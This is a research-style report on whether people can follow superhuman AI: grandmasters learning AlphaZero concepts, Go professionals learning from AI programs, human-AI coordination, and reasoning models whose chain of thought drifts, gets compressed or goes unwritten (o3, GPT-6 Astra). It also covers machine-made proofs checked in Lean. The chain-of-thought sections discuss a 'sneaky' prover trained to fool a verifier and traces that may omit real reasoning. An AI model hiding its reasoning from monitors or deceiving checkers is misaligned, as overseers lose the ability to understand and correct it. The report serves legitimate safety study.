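They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates passed both filters.

A concept can pass the novelty filter and still be known to people, because the score depends on how AlphaZero's network represents games, not on what grandmasters know.

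### Four grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. The earlier version of the paper names them, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage, and different players received different concepts.

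The players first solved puzzles without help. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, but with no name or description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The middle stage has no score because the players had the solutions in front of them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well a player could predict AlphaZero.

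| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The improvement was probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

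It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random, but there were so few that the later ones could have been easier by chance. They also acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced are less likely to do this. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, like the control used for the student networks, would have helped to settle the question. A general feel for AlphaZero's style would still make its play more legible, but it would not show that the players had learned particular concepts.

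The study is therefore a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. It suggests that the best players can learn to predict some superhuman choices after a short period of study. It doesn't show whether weaker players could do the same. It also can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the filters had already discarded any that another network could not learn from a few examples.

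### Following a plan and predicting it

The players' comments help explain the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so in one line a queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost now worked. After studying the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained why it worked. The same player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

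On another concept, a player agreed with AlphaZero's analysis of one example but could not apply the idea to a later puzzle. The player had found AlphaZero's move before the lesson, though not all the details of the plan, and said of its analysis, "Seems convincing to me." In the later puzzle, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because Black's rook could defend an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook would be badly placed there.

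Schut and colleagues noticed that players at the final stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one. In these cases, the score understates what the players had learned, because they had at least come to see the move as a serious option.

Sometimes AlphaZero and human players chose differently because they had different aims. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster understood why but called the move wrong in practice, since Black could have played on without risk and waited for a mistake. AlphaZero had trained only against itself, so it had no particular reason to make the game difficult for an opponent who might make mistakes.

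### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more people, though without the control of an experiment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo found its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one actually played. The quality of the player's move is

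100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

A move that reduces the chance of winning by 3 percentage points therefore scores 97. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game scores higher when its first new sequence appears sooner.

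Move quality changed fairly little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty also rose, even though new sequences become harder to find as more games accumulate. The two changes were connected. Before superhuman programs, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so novel moves were still worse on average, but by only 0.09 points.

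The timing suggests that people need to do more than watch a superhuman program play to learn from it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found little improvement among professionals between AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 and October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero became available. The gap between professionals and AI began to close only after Leela Zero's release. The paper attributes this to access to the AI's reasoning process. In practice, players could try a move and see the program's reply and how its evaluation changed, but they got no explanation in words.

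The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to these programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. The review also reports that the gains levelled off at about 2 percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

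### Understanding or copying

Professional Go players may have improved by memorising AI programs' moves. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) studied 749,190 moves and found the largest improvements early in the game, where memorised openings help most. Players' moves also matched the AI's suggestions more often.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had only memorised AI moves. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. So did the quality of moves played just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. The researchers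 also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record, so that ideas copied from such games would no longer count as new, and found that the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they don't rule out copying on a smaller scale. A player can learn a corner sequence by heart and use it on a board that is new as a whole, and a move that differs from KataGo's top-ranked move may be its second-ranked one. Move quality is also measured by KataGo's ratings, so players who have absorbed its style may score slightly better than they should. The most plausible explanation is that players copy some patterns and have also become better at judging when to use them.

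### When people move towards the machine

People can make a program more legible by changing how they play. When AlphaGo Zero replaced human joseki with its own, that was a clear case of drift. But in the interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that professionals now study those sequences and that they have become standard in top-level Go. The program's choices have not become more human-like since then. Something similar happened in the video game Dota 2 after the program OpenAI Five beat top players. One of them, William Lee, said in an interview quoted by Andrulis and colleagues that its style is one "we pretty much just copy now".

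A program's move-matching accuracy depends on when people played the games. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human Go. Its agreement with players rose over that period, steeply after 2017. The long earlier rise can't be the result of players copying machines, but it fits the argument that a task pushes good players towards similar moves.

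Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect in 118,348 games people played from 1600 to 2024. Superhuman programs changed the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. But his analysis focuses on the first two moves, where players have few sensible options, so it would miss most changes in how they handle the corners or the middle of the board.

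Professionals have caught up in some ways with the programs of 2016 and 2017. But programs have kept improving, and the gap can open again if human learning levels off within two years. Researchers could test this by asking professionals to predict the moves of a program released after their training.

### Why winning can hide the problem

AlphaZero can win without anyone understanding it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy guarantees at least a certain result, however the opponent plays. A program can therefore train only against itself, adopt habits that no person shares and still beat everyone.

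There is no such guarantee in cooperative games. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor and each steps to its own left or right. They score 1 if they choose the same side and pass each other, and 0 if they collide. Two copies of a program can learn "always left" and score 1 every time. If people step right 95 per cent of the time, the same program will average only 0.05 with them. More self-play won't help, because the program already gets a perfect score with its copy.

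Carroll, Shah and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with such a model. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. Much of the benefit of training with a human model came from agents adapting to their partner.

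In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program, without human data, to play a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. It was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, where players depend on one another's support, its strategy was incompatible with that of agents that had learned from human games. The training method was essentially the same, so the difference probably comes from the game. The seven-player game can have several stable ways to play, and self-play may settle on one that people don't use.

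Anchoring the program to human play helps with this. For *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus by self-play with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than all other participants who played more than two games. In Diplomacy, the penalty that makes a program more human-like also makes it more successful, because its results depend on what the other players expect and accept. Some moves were still unfamiliar, such as those of the fleets that surprised French players.

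### Strong engines with weak partners

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) made chess cooperative by pairing strong engines on the same side with a version of Maia that imitates players rated around 1100. They propose that a strong player's actions are interpretable if a weaker player can continue from them effectively, a test of legibility that requires no explanation.

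In the "tag team" game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two cannot consult. A brilliant move doesn't help if the weak partner plays next and can't see the point of it. In "hand and brain", which people also play, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak partner (the hand) chooses the move. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks slightly worse moves because they suit his partner better.

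The opposing team consisted of Leela, at a strength of about 3050 Elo, and another copy of Maia. Hamade and colleagues tried three replacements for Leela as the strong partner:

- **Tree** adds search to Maia, so it looks ahead on the assumption that everyone plays like Maia.
- **Expector** considers who might make the next two moves, predicts what each would play, and chooses the move with the best average result.
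- **Attuned** is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives each team's average score per game. The last column shows how the tag-team version of each engine did against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
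| Attuned | 55% | about 56% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Teams with any of the three new engines beat Leela's team, although Leela would easily beat each of those engines in a normal game. Being weaker than Leela doesn't by itself explain their success, because a second Maia did very badly as the strong partner.

To see where the advantage came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the chance of winning. In the tag-team games with Expector, its moves reduced that chance by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Expector's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. Expector's own moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner.

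Only part of that difference came from helping its partner. Expector also set traps for the Maia on the other team. A version built only to trick the weak opponent scored 62.5 per cent, and one built only to help its partner scored 57 per cent. In hand and brain, Tree made its partner's moves slightly worse, and at least some of its success seems to have come from the opponents' mistakes. A program that can predict weaker players well can make their task easier or harder, so its ability to work with people does not show that it is legible to them.

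How well the engines worked with a partner depended on the partner's style as well as its skill. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with models of 23 individual Lichess players, a version of Expector that used the generic Maia with the nearest rating still had a median score of 53.3 per cent, and it won significantly more than half the points with 18 of them. But when they replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish that played about as well in a very different style, the score of the Expector designed for Maia fell to 44 per cent.

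All the weak partners were programs, so these results need to be confirmed with people. The experiments also used only one strength of Leela. Running the same games with successively stronger versions would test directly for drift. If stronger versions were worse partners for the same Maia, their moves would be getting harder for a weaker player to follow up.

### Do explanations in words help?

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters with examples rather than verbal explanations to avoid errors in generated explanations. They also argue that any description of a new concept will resemble old ones, because words carry existing ideas. For example, they describe the concept behind the bishop move as a way to improve one's own pieces, restrict the opponent's and exploit weaknesses. That is true, but it fits so many good plans that a player could agree with it and still not know which move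 to expect.

Language models have made fluent explanations much easier to produce. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2025) used a chess program to identify the most important concepts in a position and a language model to turn them into commentary. Human judges found the commentary accurate, informative and fluent. This improves on commentary from a language model alone, which can invent reasons for a move. But a reader may rate a comment highly without getting any better at predicting the program's next move.

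In *State2Explanation* (2023), Das, Chernova and Kim found that people performed significantly better at Connect 4 and a spacecraft-landing game when they received concept-based explanations while playing. However, both games are far simpler than chess, and playing better is not quite the same as being able to predict the system.

The evidence that verbal explanations make superhuman moves predictable is therefore weak, and the grandmaster who found AlphaZero's analysis convincing but missed its next move is a reason for caution. A direct test would compare players who read a program's comments with players who see only its moves and continuations, and ask both groups to predict its choices in new positions. A third group could read equally fluent comments that defend inferior moves. If this group were as confident and as satisfied with the explanations as the first, players' approval would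 be very weak evidence that they understood the program.

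## Whether reasoning models keep writing in a form people can follow

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning trace, often called the chain of thought, is part of how the model reaches its answer, whereas commentary on a chess move comes after the move and may have little to do with how the program found it. The trace could make reasoning models much more legible than a Go program, provided that people can still follow it.

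### Why traces start out readable

A reasoning model is first trained to predict text, most of it written by people. When developers start rewarding it for correct answers, its early reasoning resembles the worked solutions and notes in that text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the chance to read a system's reasoning as new and fragile.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains that the design of transformers gives models a further reason to write out their reasoning on hard problems. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row. Once it has written down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and use all its layers again for the next step. The text therefore carries part of the calculation, but it doesn't need to be in good English,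 because any marks the network can read back would work. The paper lists drift from legible English among the threats to people's ability to follow the reasoning.

A reward for correct answers doesn't favour clear writing, so how much the writing changes depends on other constraints. Suppose a developer uses the KL penalty described earlier, with weight b, and treats a trace and its final answer as one action, with a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then multiplies the original probability of every correct attempt by the same factor, exp(1/b), before rescaling. If b is small, the trained model writes much as the original model did when it answered correctly.

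For example, suppose that 1 per cent of the original traces mix two languages, and that these traces succeed 60 per cent of the time, while the others succeed 40 per cent of the time. After training, the share of mixed traces is

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4),

or about 1.5 per cent. That is hardly any drift. But if the developer measures the penalty from the newest version after each round, and mixed traces keep the same advantage on new problems, their odds grow by half every round. After 12 rounds they are in the majority. With no penalty at all, gibberish that leads to the right answer earns as much as clear English, so nothing in the reward corrects a chance change in wording. Some developers also penalise length to save computing time, which favours shorthand.

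### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to testing pure outcome training in January 2025. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and for marking where the reasoning began and ended. The model became very good at mathematics, but its written reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained on a few thousand readable examples. It then added a language-consistency reward, equal to

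(words of the trace in the target language) / (all words of the trace).

DeepSeek rewarded its model for the share of words in a trace that were in the target language, so a trace with a fifth of its words in another language earned 0.8 instead of 1. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people prefer traces they can read. It also trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, both with and without the reward. Language consistency got steadily worse during training without the reward and remained stable with it. With the reward, the mathematics score was about the same and the coding score was slightly lower.

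The experiment with the smaller model is some of the best evidence of drift in this report's sense, since only the reward differed between the two runs. It also suggests that this kind of drift can be prevented without giving up much. But the reward depends only on how many of the words are in English, so a trace could earn full marks with English words in an order that makes no sense, and a bilingual reader might easily follow a trace that earns 0.8.

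Evidence is mixed on whether R1's traces are much clearer overall than R1-Zero's. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, had an AI model rate traces for illegibility. R1 scored 4.30, only a little better than R1-Zero's 4.59. Some people who have read many of R1's traces reject this result and say the traces are nearly always ordinary English.

### Training answers for a weaker checker

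A more ambitious approach is to reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), shortly before the company released its first reasoning model. They first showed that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right can make its solutions harder to check.

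They then trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, along with two provers. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. The same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method can also produce errors that are harder to spot.

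The helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Their result is encouraging because the benefit carried over to people. However, the problems were easy by current standards, and the solutions were far shorter than the thousands of tokens a reasoning model may write.

### Can a weaker model finish the job?

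In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) extended the idea of a weaker reader to long traces. They gave 12 open models 7,033 problems each, producing 84,396 traces. The problems were 5,000 from mathematics competitions (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from the US law school admissions test (LSAT).

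Roytburg and colleagues cut each trace off at many points, from near the beginning to the end, and gave the partial traces to two weaker models. These had 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters, and neither was specifically trained in reasoning. Each could add up to 1,024 tokens before it had to answer. The researchers measured a trace's usefulness as the share of answers the weaker models got right, averaged over all the cut-off points. A trace that skips essential steps should score badly, because the weaker models cannot fill them in. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that all 12 models had solved.

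| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
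| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that more accurate models tended to write traces that helped a weaker reader less (correlation −0.39, 95 per cent interval −0.42 to −0.36). Controlling for length barely changed the correlation (−0.37).

The trend has important exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth and third. The correlation between the accuracy and usefulness ranks in the table, which combine all three sets of problems, is only about −0.17. Without OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, it is about +0.27. Twelve models are too few to establish a general law, and the differences may depend more on how each company trains its models than on how capable the models are.

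The usefulness scores seem fairly robust. The two weaker readers ranked the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90). Because a trace might score well just by stating the answer early, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The average agreement between the new ranking and the old one was 0.84.

They also measured how evenly help for the weaker model is spread through a trace. They found the point in each trace at which the weaker model first answered correctly, then calculated the entropy of these points across traces. The entropy is low if the points cluster, for instance because the crucial step always comes at the end. Models with more useful traces tended to have lower entropy (−0.51).

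In a further test, small models judged whether a trace was correct. In mathematics, they judged more reliably when the trace came from a model with a high usefulness score. When they looked for errors that the reasoning models had made on their own, they scored 0.85 on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.80 on those from Kimi-K2-Thinking, but only 0.47 on those from GPT-OSS-120B, using a measure that combines errors caught and false alarms avoided (1 is perfect). The link between usefulness and reliable judgement was weaker for the logic puzzles. It disappeared for the science questions once length was taken into account, probably because the small models did not know the facts needed to check the traces.

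All the readers in these experiments were small models standing in for people, and people might rank the traces differently. Longer traces were generally more useful to the weaker models (correlation 0.68). OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second for usefulness, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B. Repeating each step may help a small model but could tire a person. Kirchner and colleagues did find that legibility to a small model carried over to people, but their method trained directly for legibility.

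Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether existing reward models favour useful traces. Among traces with correct answers, the models' scores had almost no relation to usefulness, so training on those scores would not be expected to preserve it. The researchers suggest making legibility a separate objective.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company has tried not to supervise the reasoning process, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide its ideas there. If developers reward a trace for how it reads, they may get one that reads well but omits some of the real reasoning. Without any supervision, however, nothing in the training keeps the trace readable. A reward that only counts the words in one language probably carries less risk of omission than one based on a reader's judgement of the content, because it doesn't depend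 on what the trace says.

### The odd words in o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, became the main example of how an unsupervised trace can become hard to read. It sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". It also used some odd words very often, such as "overshadow", which appeared up to 60,000 times as often on science questions as in ordinary web text.

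In 2026, researchers argued online about what o3 shows. One side thinks that training on outcomes makes the meanings of words drift by default. People keep their languages fairly stable because they have to understand each other, but a model's trace has no other reader whose understanding affects the reward. A person's private notes can similarly become useless to anyone else without being in code. Versions of o3 from before its safety training support this view, because they already used some words in new senses, though they lacked most of the strange repetition.

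This side also discounts the readable traces of other models, because developers may have shaped those traces in training. For instance, DeepSeek trained R1 on readable examples, and Anthropic has said it directly rewarded the traces of earlier Claude models. Later Claude models had no such reward, but they first learned to imitate traces from the earlier ones.

Others think o3's strange writing is an accident of how OpenAI trained it. No other company's models are known to write anything as strange, although several are more capable than o3 and probably had more training on outcomes. The repetition also looks useless. In one case, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. GPT-5's similar wording may come from o3, if OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's traces. The two models would then not be independent evidence.

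What looks like a new private language can turn out to be human shorthand. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training penalised long traces, drops verbs and abbreviates names as it works through a problem. In one puzzle about animals it shortened "Dog" to "Dg", although "Dog" is one token for the model and "Dg" is two. One passage of its shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. An efficient new code would not be longer than English, but a model imitating hurried human notes could easily make this mistake. In another trace, a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that is pronounced the same as the right one, a typical slip for someone typing Chinese phonetically.

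Both sides accept that the repetition in o3 probably serves no purpose, and neither expects a model to invent a whole language from nothing. They disagree about whether meanings would drift if developers did nothing to prevent it. The language mixing in R1-Zero and in DeepSeek's smaller model favours the side that expects drift, at least of a mild kind. But wording as odd as o3's seems to be specific to OpenAI, and the drift theory is very hard to test because it explains every readable trace by pressure that nobody can observe.

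A better test would start several copies of one base model on different example traces, then reward them only for correct answers, with no later training on edited traces. Unusual meanings should accumulate in all the copies if drift is the default, whereas copies that start from clear examples should stay clear if o3 was an accident. Researchers could also replace the odd words in a trace with plain English, let the model continue from there and see whether its accuracy drops. If it doesn't, the model didn't need the odd words, and a developer could remove them with little downside.

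Outsiders can't do much of this with the strongest commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left such models out because their developers release only summaries of the traces, and a summary can be clear even if the trace is not.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Unreadable text and unwritten reasoning are different problems, and a model could have either without the other. People can sometimes work out what an odd word means from how the model uses it elsewhere. If the model doesn't write a step down, they have only the network's activations to decipher.

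GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is mainly an example of a model leaving reasoning unwritten. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its reasoning traces are shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely to put its reasoning into words and has less need to do so.

OpenAI tested how well a second model could infer what Astra had done from its trace alone, such as which steps it had used to solve a mathematics problem. The second model could generally infer less from Astra's traces than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The gap mostly closed when the traces were longer, but it remained in some tests, including one with health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced the answers. In that test, the reasons in Astra's traces appeared to be independent of the opinion, but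 its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A shorter trace therefore does not always mean that the system as a whole explains less.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. It estimated how long a person would need for the problems that a model solves half the time. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, estimates that general progress alone would have raised the figure to about 5 to 9 minutes. It therefore looks for a further cause, though such problems in the training data could account for some of the excess.

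The reasoning Astra writes out is still mostly readable. The institute found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases. It expected some of these phrases, but not all, to make sense to a reader who knew the context. These tests covered single exchanges, and there were early signs that the traces become less legible later in a long task.

Just before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed the change partly to Astra's design. The article reported that OpenAI had improved the model with a technique that also makes it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, runs some of the network's layers several times before the model writes the next token. If a network has F layers that run once and B layers that run r times, its depth is

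F + r × B.

If 20 layers of a hypothetical 80-layer network run four times each, the depth becomes 60 + 4 × 20 = 140, and the network can take more steps in a row without writing anything down. With enough repeats, a model might hardly need to write out its reasoning.

OpenAI disputes the report. It told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Pachocki wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The invented network above, at 1.75 times its original depth, would also be within that limit. OpenAI researchers said they had restricted the technique to keep the reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about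 Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Reports that OpenAI deliberately limited what the traces reveal to improve performance remain unconfirmed (TNW, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

OpenAI's explanation is that better training on text lets models solve more problems without written steps. Pachocki adds that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, tool use and exchanges with other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. The first part of this explanation fits what happened in Hex, where AlphaZero's search found the right replies before its network learned to play them without search. A language model may likewise learn to solve in one pass problems it used to work out in writing.

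If OpenAI is right, the loss of written reasoning is a direct result of progress, and avoiding recurrent depth would not prevent it. Two months later, a larger OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), partly supported this account. It found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. But it also found that some changes in architecture have the same effect, so design can matter even if it was not the main cause in Astra. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare models that predict text equally well, with and without repeated layers.

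## Machine-made proofs and designs that can be checked but may not be understood

A mathematical proof is easier to judge than a reasoning trace, because it is right or wrong regardless of how its author found it. In 2026, AI systems proved many theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which makes mathematics a useful test of legibility outside games. A computer can check many of these proofs even if nobody understands them.

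### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63 per cent of these problems fully solved and another 27 per cent solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A sign error soon led OpenAI to withdraw three of the papers that had no Lean code. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

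### What Lean checks

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such checking usually takes too many steps to do by hand. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check proofs, so nobody needs to trust the proofs themselves. An AI system can therefore find a proof by any method, and the kernel will reject it if a step breaks the rules.

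Before relying on a Lean proof, Buzzard asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Software can do most of these checks, but a person has to compare the formal statement with the theorem. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as meaningful, although nobody could prove it.

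An expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false.

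Lean code may also cover only part of a paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the accompanying papers claim there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

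Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof, according to a summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). When the two differ in this way, a reader could study the written argument closely and still not know why the checked proof works.

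### Reading the October papers

Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, a day after the release, that people had understood almost none of the proofs. He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked towards for much of her career. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to approximate better than known methods do.

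Moshkovitz thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. When she asked Astra for the main properties of one component, Astra had to combine claims from all over the paper.

She also found the mathematics strange. The proof uses a new, recursively constructed error-correcting code, unlike the two codes specialists would expect, and she called it "some alien craziness". But she thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist, and that people have a lot to learn from the AI's approach. Her complaints about the writing are separate from the strangeness of the code, because a clearer paper could present the same construction.

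Some evidence suggests that better writing was possible from the start. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports that a colleague asked Claude for a better version of the Unique Games paper and got one. The commentator expects people to produce enlightening accounts of these proofs, but thinks it will take time. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they said could be hard to understand and lacked some citations.

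Other results rely more on known ideas. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Leech and colleagues quote one assessment that the proof contains "nothing much" that is original. By the paper's own account, its contribution is to make two existing methods work together. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Both judgements may be right, since familiar methods can lead to an unexpected result.

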